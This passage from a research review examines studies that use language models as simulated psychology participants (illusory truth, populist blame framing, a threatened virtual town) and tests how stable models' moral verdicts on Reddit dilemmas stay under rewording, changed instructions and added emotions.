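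The same summaries made other people more confident. Among those whose initial confidence had room to rise, 25.9% became more confident after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Whether people's views strengthened or weakened depended largely on whether most others agreed with them. Views weakened 27.3% of the time among people who discovered that they were in the minority, compared with 7.9% among people in the majority. The experimenters could randomly assign who saw the split but not who was in the minority, so people with unusual verdicts may already have been easier to unsettle. However, the pattern held when the analysis took their initial confidence into account.

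Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of showing participants the share of commenters on each side who sounded certain. On its own, this signal raised weakening to 10.6%. When participants saw both signals, weakening was 12.1%, lower than with the split alone. The certainty of people who agreed with them was still associated with less weakening, but the certainty of opponents no longer had a clear association with it. Participants seem to have treated confidence on their own side as a reason to hold firm and largely discounted it on the other side. This could protect a minority view from majority pressure, whether the view is sound or mistaken.

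People who shift in this way received no arguments and no new facts about the dispute, but they did see a real tally of at least 50 verdicts. That is considerably more evidence than a model gets from an unverifiable mention of "several credible reviewers". If other people's moral opinions are evidence, it is sensible to become less sure after finding oneself outnumbered, especially if the voters reached their verdicts independently. However, users of a public forum can read one another's comments, so fifty votes may reflect far fewer than fifty independent judgements. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the revised judgements were any better. They also oversampled closely divided disputes, where a small amount of doubt is most likely to change someone's mind.

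## Language models answering experiments designed for people

Researchers can give a language model the same experiments they give people. They write a prompt with three parts: a description of the person to imitate, the material that person would read, and the questionnaire. For Marta's case, they might describe a 52-year-old tenant who has lived in the building for twenty years, include the threat version of the story, and ask how wrong it was to change the lock. If they repeat this for a few hundred invented tenants and give half of them the plain version, the result looks much like a psychology experiment.

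If the simulated tenants judge Marta more leniently after the threat version, researchers can test whether real tenants do the same. The simulation doesn't establish how the model would advise a user who asked in earnest. A model could in principle predict every human bias and still give advice free of them, just as a novelist can write a convincing bigot without sharing the bigot's opinions.

### GPT-3 and the repeated statement

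Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, proposed that researchers could use language models to study influence, much as drug researchers use mice. Earlier work had compared models' fixed views or personalities with people's. Griffin and colleagues wanted to know whether models' answers would also change as people's do. They used text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused their method and materials.

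Their first study tested the illusory truth effect on 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 simulated participants. The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 statements, then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. They rated the statements from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was).

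GPT-3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so the researchers began the second prompt with a summary of the first round, with lines such as "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green'" followed by the rating. They had considered training the model further on the statements, but that seemed to them more like learning facts at school. The summary gave the model a written record of the repetition, whereas people had only their memory. The prompt also didn't describe anyone in particular, so the answers are about as close to the model's own truth ratings as to a simulation of a person's.

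If $r$ is a statement's average rating when new and $r'$ its average after an earlier exposure, the fitted line is

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the change for a statement in the middle of the scale, at 3.5. The tilt is how much the change grows or shrinks away from the middle. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3. These figures are for statements that participants had first rated on something other than truth.

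Repetition raised ratings most for statements that had seemed false. A doubtful statement that averages 2.5 when new rises to 2.91 in people (2.5 + 0.26 + 0.15) and 3.22 in GPT-3 (2.5 + 0.54 + 0.18), while a statement that starts at 5 rises only to about 5.04 in people and 5.27 in GPT-3. GPT-3's offset of 0.54 is about twice the human offset of 0.26, but its confidence interval (0.22 to 0.95) overlaps the human one (0.12 to 0.39), so the model may not have been any more susceptible than people.

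Repetition produced no significant offset in ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, in people or in GPT-3. A general tendency to give higher numbers to familiar sentences would have raised those ratings too. However, earlier exposure did draw GPT-3's extreme ratings of importance and sentiment towards the middle, with a tilt of −0.19 for each and intervals that exclude zero.

The truth effect also vanished, in both people and GPT-3, when the first rating was about truth. This fits research on people, in which an early judgement of truth is associated with a much smaller effect. GPT-3, however, may simply have copied its earlier truth rating, which was included in the summary.

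Although the averages were similar, GPT-3's ratings of individual statements differed greatly from people's. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, the maximum. The effect of repetition also varied much more between statements in GPT-3 than in people, and Griffin and colleagues warn that another team's list of statements might give a different result.

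They offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. The network might contain some trace of having processed a statement before, which would resemble processing fluency in people. Or the model might imitate a pattern in its training text, where people often treat frequently repeated claims as true. The difference matters for moral judgements. If a model imitates whatever people's writing reveals about them, it might also imitate their growing leniency towards familiar wrongs, even if it has no anger to fade. A mechanism that links familiarity only to truth gives no reason to expect this leniency.

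### News that blames politicians or immigrants

The second study copied a large experiment on out-group threat from *The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion and mobilisation* (Bos and colleagues, 2019). In early 2017, Bos and colleagues showed a short online news item to people in 15 countries, most of them European, and kept 7,286 participants after removing careless respondents. In every version, an invented foundation warned that the country's citizens would soon be able to afford less. The neutral version gave only the facts of the forecast. The others presented hardworking citizens as victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both.

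Blaming someone adds a claim about causes, so this is not strictly framing. It is still closer to Marta's threat version than most experiments on people are, because the forecast stays the same.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy had to change. The persuasion score is the average of these two ratings, and the mobilisation score is the average of their willingness to share the article, discuss it with a friend and sign a petition. Before reading the article, they had answered questions about relative deprivation, the feeling of getting less than one deserves while others profit.

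Griffin and colleagues turned this into a half-completed survey. The prompt listed a simulated participant's country, age, gender, education, politics and answers to the deprivation questions, followed by one version of the article. GPT-3 then supplied the next rating. The team planned to simulate all 7,286 participants but reached its monthly spending cap after 2,153. The table shows how much each element changed the scores.

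| Change in score (1 to 7 scale) | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, blaming politicians | +0.079 | +0.478 |
| Persuasion, blaming immigrants | −0.118 | −0.927 |
| Mobilisation, blaming politicians | +0.037 (not significant) | +0.463 |
| Mobilisation, blaming immigrants | −0.243 | −1.090 |
| Mobilisation, extra effect of blaming politicians per point of deprivation | +0.062 | 0.000 (not significant) |
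| Mobilisation, extra effect of blaming immigrants per point of deprivation | +0.086 | −0.025 (not significant) |

The main effects have the same signs in GPT-3 as in people, but different sizes. Blaming immigrants reduced persuasion nearly eight times as much in GPT-3 as in people. GPT-3's scores also varied less, which makes the contrast greater. If equal numbers read each version, the two persuasion effects would account for about half of the variation in GPT-3's scores and about 0.3% in people's. Forecasts of how much a hostile article sways the public would therefore be badly wrong if they were based on the simulation.

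The backfire surprised Bos and colleagues, who had predicted that blaming immigrants would make the article more persuasive. They suggest that readers may have found it far-fetched to blame immigrants for a fall in purchasing power and mentally argued against it. They also suggest that some readers may have agreed with the article but hidden it because agreement would have looked prejudiced. The effect may also have come mainly from tolerant readers, but the experiment didn't test this.

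GPT-3's effect could have the same sign as the human one for different reasons. Articles that blame immigrants for economic trouble attract a lot of hostile commentary, and a model trained on that commentary may predict that a reader will disagree. Training a model to avoid offensive text could also make it less likely to agree with such an article. For politicians, Griffin and colleagues suggest that the word "politician", as people use it, partly means someone whose actions often turn out badly, which makes a decline attributed to politicians more believable. None of these explanations requires the model to feel threatened or to worry about its reputation. The matching sign is therefore evidence that the model can predict a surprising human result, but weak evidence that it responds this way for the same reasons people do.

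The last two rows of the table concern deprivation. Among people, the effect of blaming immigrants on mobilisation was about −0.598 + 0.086 × deprivation. That is a fall of 0.51 points for someone at the bottom of the deprivation scale and almost no change for someone at the top. GPT-3's answers showed no such pattern. Each extra point of deprivation raised a character's mobilisation score by 0.125, whatever the article said.

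The simulation may be partly at fault. The researchers had no data linking deprivation with politics or education, so they combined these traits at random in their invented participants. If resentful people react differently because of their politics, GPT-3's prompts didn't reflect that connection. The prompts were also all in English, while people read the article in their own language. The training text may have contained little trace of the pattern, or the model may have been unable to combine so many parts of the prompt. A model without emotional reactions might also fail to reproduce an effect that depends on resentment. Rerunning the simulation with realistic combinations of traits would at least test the first explanation.

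### Four newer models, four patterns

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested whether newer models respond to repetition as GPT-3 did. They chose small models, which researchers favour for simulating social media because they are fast. The four were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed. The model then rated four claims from 1 to 7, the repeated one and three new ones. The claims were the 100 statements from the GPT-3 study, which are not available online. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings, using ten sets of surrounding posts for each claim and three identical reruns of each set. The table gives the average rating of repeated claims minus that of new ones.

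| Rating | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a general preference for the familiar. Repetition didn't change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but it lowered its interest ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while all its other ratings fell.

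The verdict on Gemma seems generous. In the 2023 study, repetition raised people's truth ratings but not their other ratings, while Gemma also rated repeated claims as more important and more cheerful. The difference between rises of 0.98 and 0.70 is one of degree, and it could depend on how much room each scale left for ratings to rise. None of the four models cleanly reproduced the human pattern, which is a good reason not to claim that language models in general do or don't show the illusory truth effect. Larger models may also behave differently.

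The reruns gave practically identical ratings, even at a temperature of 1. But differences between feeds, the unrelated posts shown around a claim, accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the claims themselves. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained 6.4%. For moral questions, getting the same answer each time from one prompt is therefore not a sufficient check, because the answer may depend on incidental text that stays the same in every rerun.

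### A town whose residents feel threatened

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied threat with a virtual town instead of a survey. The town's 25 residents had jobs, personalities and memories, and Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, wrote what they did and said over three simulated days. The researchers randomly divided the residents into Group A and Group B. Depending on the condition, the software repeatedly told each resident that they felt a realistic threat (to safety and resources) from the other group, a symbolic one (to values and traditions), both, or neither. Each condition ran ten times.

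A larger model then labelled hostile acts, such as a resident disrupting a meeting to announce a plan to dismantle Group B. Other software flagged hateful and moral language in the conversations. Each number in the table is a coefficient on the logarithm of an hourly rate, so larger numbers mean a larger proportional increase in that rate. The last column shows how much to add to or subtract from the two threats' separate effects when both occur together.

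| Outcome | Realistic threat | Symbolic threat | Adjustment for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Hateful language | 0.98 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Moral language about loyalty, authority and purity | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Moral language about harm and fairness | 0.64 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

When residents already felt a realistic threat, a symbolic one added almost nothing to hostile acts (0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01). For attitudes, however, both threats increased residents' bias towards their own group, and the two effects were roughly additive. This fits an experiment by Stephan, Renfro and colleagues, in which people's attitudes towards immigrants were most negative when the description they read contained both kinds of threat.

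The rise in moral language is the result closest to moral judgement, but it is hard to interpret because the software recorded the topic of the moral language and not its conclusion. "It's unfair that they take our homes" and "It's unfair to blame them for this" are both about fairness but reach opposite conclusions. More talk about fairness could therefore accompany harsher verdicts on Group B, more lenient verdicts on attacks against it, or neither.

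The manipulation was also much more direct than a framing. A reader of Marta's threat version can ignore the word "outsiders", but the town's residents were given a standing instruction that they felt threatened. The simulation therefore shows how the model writes frightened characters, but it can't show whether an alarming description would frighten them. The choice of model also matters. The researchers picked Mistral because, in preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either produced no hostility or refused to write it.

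Abdurahman and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for 120 short texts about a threat, subtracted the average for 120 similar texts without one, and treated the difference as the model's internal representation of that threat. They built a representation of hostility in a similar way. Adding it to the activations while the model wrote raised the hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, as rated by GPT-4o. Adding the threat representations also raised hostility, though much less.

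This model has an internal representation of threat that affects what it writes. That makes it more plausible that threatening language could influence a model's moral verdicts through a process loosely similar to the one in people. It doesn't establish that the model has anything like fear or anger, because a program would presumably need some internal representation of hostility just to write good villains.

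### Imitating people or repeating the literature

A model might match a published experiment because its training text included the experiment. Bos and colleagues published their findings more than three years before GPT-3 answered the same questions. But their paper reports that blaming immigrants backfired especially among people who felt less deprived, and GPT-3 did not reproduce that pattern. If it had been repeating the paper, we might expect it to get this right too. The repetition study is less open to this problem because its statements were new, but text about the illusory truth effect itself is widespread.

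The clearest evidence comes from moral ratings. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of those scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a word or two, sometimes only a single letter. They then collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

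| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly mosquito | +1.22 | −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

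Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or above on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Even the ratings of Centaur, which its developers had trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25 points.

This is the opposite of a framing effect. The facts changed and the verdict should have changed with them, but often it didn't. A model that sticks to a familiar sentence in this way would look consistent in a test that only reworded cases.

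Schröder and colleagues infer that models generalise from similar wording more than from similar meaning, and that the original match depended on scenarios close to the training text. The first point is well supported for these models, but the second is less certain. People's average ratings of the original acts were all either below about −1.9 or above about +2.3, so a model could reach a high correlation just by separating obviously wrong acts from obviously kind ones, even if none of the items were in its training text. The altered acts are odder, and people's average ratings of them are closer together, which makes any correlation harder to achieve. A model might also treat "elderly mosquito" as a mistake, although the instructions said that strange words were not errors. All four models are also old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may well respond to the changed meaning.

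The critics conclude that psychologists should not use models as participants. They also cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that researchers would have to check each simulation against human data, so they might as well use the human data. Defenders can reply that a simulation costs a few hundred dollars and could help researchers choose which human experiments to run. That seems reasonable, since the GPT-3 study got the direction of the result on immigrants right, and testing people would have revealed its errors in size. Replacing the human test with simulated participants is much harder to defend.

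### Too many agreeing participants

Simulated participants also resemble one another too closely. GPT-3's persuasion scores had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.37 for people, and its mobilisation scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.76. Its answers also varied far less by country than people's did, and in a different way. For the beard-cutting scenario with "shame", the standard deviation was 1.8 for people's ratings and 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini's. This last comparison is a little unfair because Schröder and colleagues sent the same prompt ten times without asking the model to imitate ten different people.

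When the answers of simulated participants vary little, a standardised effect can look very large even though the answers have barely moved. A shift of 0.2 points is a Cohen's *d* of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 2, but a *d* of 2 if it is 0.1. Significance tests can also mislead, because a standard test may treat a thousand near-copies of one answer as a thousand independent opinions. Shifts in points on the original scale are safer to compare, provided that the researcher has also varied the cases and the surrounding text.

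### The experiments still missing

A more basic limitation is that most of these studies didn't ask about right and wrong. GPT-3 rated whether trivia statements were true and how well the economy would do. The four newer models rated trivia, and the residents of the virtual town acted and talked. Schröder and colleagues collected moral ratings, but they changed the facts of the cases rather than adding a threat or repeating anything.

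The studies closest to testing the effect of threat put other text before a moral question. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) examines whether long negative narratives gradually change a model's moral reasoning. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests context irrelevant to the moral question and reports several cases in which it led models to behave immorally. Both papers make an effect of threat more plausible, but a gloomy story can change a model's answers without presenting any group as dangerous. An experiment on out-group threat would need to present the same story with and without a menacing group, then ask an unrelated moral question.

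A search of the preprint server arXiv found no test of the moral repetition effect on a language model, though a single search could easily have missed one. The experiment would be easy to run, because some of the scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used come from Effron's research on the effect. A researcher would only need to show a model each act several times before asking for a rating. In people, the effect is about 1.5 points out of 100, which corresponds to 0.12 points on the scale from −4 to +4. GPT-4o-mini's answers to several of the original scenarios were steady enough that a researcher could detect a shift that small with ten runs.

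## Moral dilemmas retold with the same facts

A more direct test of a model's own moral verdicts is to give it a real dispute, retell the dispute with the same facts, and compare the answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They chose posts from January to March 2025 so that the models were less likely to have been trained on them.

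Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. It wasn't one of the judges, because a model may favour text it wrote itself. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each version once, which produced 129,156 judgements. All four are old models by late 2026. The table shows how often each edit changed the verdict.

| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight disappear | 7.9% |
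| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Remove Reddit language, keep the first person | "AITA for saying…" becomes "Am I at fault for saying…" | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Add self-criticism | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
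| Add blame from others | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Admit a pattern | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Add self-justification | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Add support from others | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Report the other party's pattern | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% |

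The first three are surface edits, and their flip rate averaged 7.5%. The two changes of narrator averaged 24.3%, and the six persuasion cues averaged 10.8%. The noise floor averaged 8.3%.

### Small edits and careless rewriting

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Change of narrator | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
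| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise, which is reasonable for DeepSeek but doubtful for GPT-4.1. Because of how they compute the noise floor, chance alone produces flips at only one to two thirds of that floor when a model's answers vary between two labels. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% observed. Trivial edits therefore probably changed some of its verdicts, though not many.

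Some of the edits may also have been less trivial than intended. The two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts also looked for unintended changes, and one marked 19 posts while the other marked 8. They agreed on 75 of the 100, so they can have marked only one post in common, and at least one reviewer noticed a change in 26 posts. Most of these changes were presumably small, since nearly all the posts still passed overall, but it is a little worrying that the reviewers marked almost entirely different posts.

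### A new narrator or a new question

The effect of changing the narrator looks like the most important result. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the narrator changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation.

Many of these flips must have a cause other than a change in perspective. In the first-person version, the same narrator tells the same story without the Reddit slang, and 21.3% of verdicts still flip.

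The instructions are a likely cause. The prompt for the original posts named the forum, asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and listed the forum's labels. The prompt for the first-person rewrites asked the model to judge an ethical dilemma, with labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole, so a model can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradicting itself. The 24.3% therefore reflects changes to both the story and the question.

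The difference between the two rewrites, 27.3% against 21.3%, is a better guide to the effect of perspective, but it is still rough because the third-person version had its own prompt and lost some information. Gemini had to refer to people by their roles, and in one rewrite it changed "my ex", a man who had given the narrator his old gaming chair, to "their partner". Whether the couple has separated seems relevant to who should keep the chair, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict on that post.

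Telling a story in the first or third person could still affect a model's judgement. People who describe their own quarrels choose what to mention, so a reader may reasonably discount a flattering first-person account more than a neutral third-person one. A sycophantic model, however, should side with "I" more than with "the main person". *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared 36 responses to first-person accounts of ambiguous situations with 36 responses to third-person accounts of comparable ones. Models sided with the narrator's interpretation in 13 of the first-person cases and 7 of the third-person ones. Sycophancy would produce a difference in this direction, but a gap of six responses could easily be chance.

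*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a stricter design. It instructs a model to rewrite a Reddit post as a story about "Person A" while keeping every material fact, and the story always ends with the question of whether Person A acted wrongly. The comparison covers only who is at fault for the act, so two answers that both call the act wrong count as the same even if only one opens with sympathy.

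Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that third-person stories drew more confident explanations. The number of confident words such as "clearly", minus the number of hedges such as "perhaps", rose by 0.082 per 100 words. Explanations averaged about 90 words, so this amounts to one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in roughly thirteen explanations, which is too small a difference for users to notice.

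### Confessions, excuses and a cup of tea

News that the other party has behaved badly before is evidence, as is the narrator's admission of a pattern, so a changed verdict may be sensible. The edits could even reverse a fact, because if a post described the behaviour as out of character, Gemini had instructions to remove that remark before adding the admission.

Self-criticism and self-justification seem to change the story less, since they report only the narrator's opinion. Cues that blamed the narrator generally raised the share of verdicts against the narrator. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator produced the largest shift, 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification was meant to lower the share of verdicts against the narrator but raised it by 1.9 points.

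The three kinds of cue meant to clear the narrator moved 1,404 verdicts from cleared to blamed and only 938 from blamed to cleared. Simple sycophancy predicts the opposite, because a model that sides with its user should be more lenient after reading "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Part of the imbalance may arise because most narrators were cleared to begin with, so fewer verdicts could change in their favour.

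Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate the effect with a post by a man whose girlfriend suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to change her mind. She is upset because she feels judged and fears that she couldn't come to him if the tea made her anxious. He accepts that she can make her own decisions but finds it hard to support a choice that he thinks will harm her. He ends the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her.

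Three of the four models said that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The three models that had blamed no one now blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

The man does the same thing in the kitchen in both versions. But a man who asks whether he was wrong seems open to his girlfriend's side of the story, while one who declares his innocence may be more likely to nudge her again. "Am I the asshole?" can be a question about what sort of partner he is or about whether he wronged her by asking "are you sure?" Declaring his innocence is a reason to judge him more harshly on the first question, but it seems irrelevant to the second.

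The edit removed his doubt as well as adding confidence. In another post, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding a claim of justification. The backfire could therefore be a response to the missing remorse as much as to the self-defence. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to add the self-justifying sentence without removing the regret.

The tea case is also less stable than most. Its eleven edited versions produced 44 verdicts, and 26 of these were flips, 24 of them from clearing the boyfriend to blaming him. Most verdicts in the study did not flip.

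### Which verdicts flip

Verdicts that treated both sides alike flipped most. The reported flip rate was 54.0% for original verdicts that no one was at fault, 50.6% for those that everyone was, 29.8% for those against the narrator and 8.9% for those against the other party. This makes sense because a verdict that everyone is at fault changes as soon as the model excuses either side.

The percentages are inconsistent. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the originals. If those verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and all the others at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%. They also give 30.2% for "no one at fault" in their discussion of the tea case. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

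Some flips matter more than others to the person asking. Overall, 58.0% of flips moved the narrator between blamed and cleared, but the share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. Most of GPT-4.1's flips only changed whether someone else shared the blame or the credit. Among dilemmas on which at least one model flipped, agreement between pairs of models rose by 1.8 points after the edits, which suggests that in some flips an outlying model moved to the majority view.

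The link between a model's uncertainty and its flips is probably weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, but the body gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The body's values are more reliable because they come from a split sample. One run supplies the original verdict and fourteen others are used to measure uncertainty, so a single odd answer can't inflate both the flips and the uncertainty.

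Even these correlations are less informative than they seem, because an unsettled verdict often flips without any edit. At a normalised entropy of 0.4, the fitted curves predict flips in 35% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. A 66 to 34 split between two labels, for example, has that entropy, and two runs of an identical prompt would then disagree about 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, identical runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, but the predicted flip rate is 15% to 25%. The edits may therefore have had their clearest effect on verdicts that looked settled. This matters in practice because a user who gets the same answer twice could easily conclude that it is secure.

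### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed how they asked for the verdict. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

The researchers conclude that instructions matter more than any edit to the story, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They tested the edits on all the posts, where the stable verdict against the other party is by far the most common. To test the instructions, they chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so the less stable verdicts were heavily over-represented. The system prompt, as printed, also shortens the definitions of the labels, so the wording of the instructions changed along with their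 position. It is safer to conclude that changing the instructions can flip many verdicts in close cases.

An earlier paper, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), had similar results with dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of answers from Llama 2 7B and 20% from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping the order of the options changed who Mistral 7B would save in 78% of cases, presumably because it kept choosing the same label. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

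A model's tendency to pick a particular label can look like a moral preference. In the earlier study that Oh and Demberg re-examined, the option that saved pets at the expense of humans was labelled "Case 1" about three quarters of the time. A model that tended to pick "Case 1" regardless of what it described would have appeared to favour pets over people.

In the Reddit study's most striking result, verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the models received no instructions. They saw only the post, as they might from an ordinary user, and answered in free text. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigned each answer a label. Models tended to offer support and practical advice, and GPT-4.1-mini found no verdict in 21.0% of the answers to unedited posts.

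Part of the fall may come from the labelling. In a validation sample, GPT-4.1-mini labelled 40% of answers "no verdict", while human readers did so for 15% to 19%, so it may have missed some gentle criticism. But even if every missing verdict had been against the narrator, the total would be about 30%, still below 38.2%. The models seem to blame users less when they don't have to give a label.

The free answer isn't necessarily dishonest. A friend who thinks you were wrong may reasonably start with how to repair the friendship, and may never say that you were wrong. But the person who wrote the post asked for a verdict at the end of it. Anyone who takes the absence of blame for approval will be mistaken about what the same model would answer if pressed.

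Letting models reason first did little to make their verdicts more consistent. Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) had an overall flip rate of 19.4% when only the structured instructions varied. The fairest comparisons are between the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions 69.2% of the time with reasoning and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% and 58.6%.

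When the models rechecked their reasoning under every set of instructions, their verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked it. Different models tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, so rechecking looks more like a sign that a case is hard than a cause of the instability.

### Adding an emotion

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested a smaller edit, a word or phrase naming what the narrator feels. The main material was 4,678 one-line situations that divide opinion, taken from the same Reddit forum. GPT-5.1 wrote a positive and a negative version of each. For example, a narrator who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter is "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

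They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, taken from the ETHICS benchmark. These come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. It is reasonable, for example, to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your birthday, and unreasonable to expect it because you cheated on him. For each group, the gap is

$$G = \bar{s}_{\text{reasonable}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unreasonable}}$$

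where $\bar{s}$ is the average rating of the two claims of that kind. A reversal occurs when adding the emotion changes the sign of $G$. If the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, the gap is 2.5. If anger brings the averages to 4.0 and 4.5, the gap is −0.5.

| Model | Rating shift, positive emotion | Rating shift, negative emotion | Reversals, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
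| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |

The rating shifts are for the Reddit situations and the reversals are for the ETHICS groups. In the abstract, Saim and Jiang say the effect can reverse binary moral judgements in up to 20% of cases. The 20% figure is for Llama 3.1 8B with negative emotions, and the model gave ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. The formula also counts it as a reversal when a gap shrinks to zero, or when a model that had ranked the claims the wrong way round ranks them correctly.

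Within both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had fewer reversals. Emotion may affect its ratings less, or it may have started with a wider gap between the reasonable and unreasonable claims, so that a bigger change was needed to reverse their order. Saim and Jiang also found that emotion narrowed the gap by any amount in 18% to 58% of groups. This is weak evidence, because random variation in the ratings would narrow the gap about as often as it widened it.

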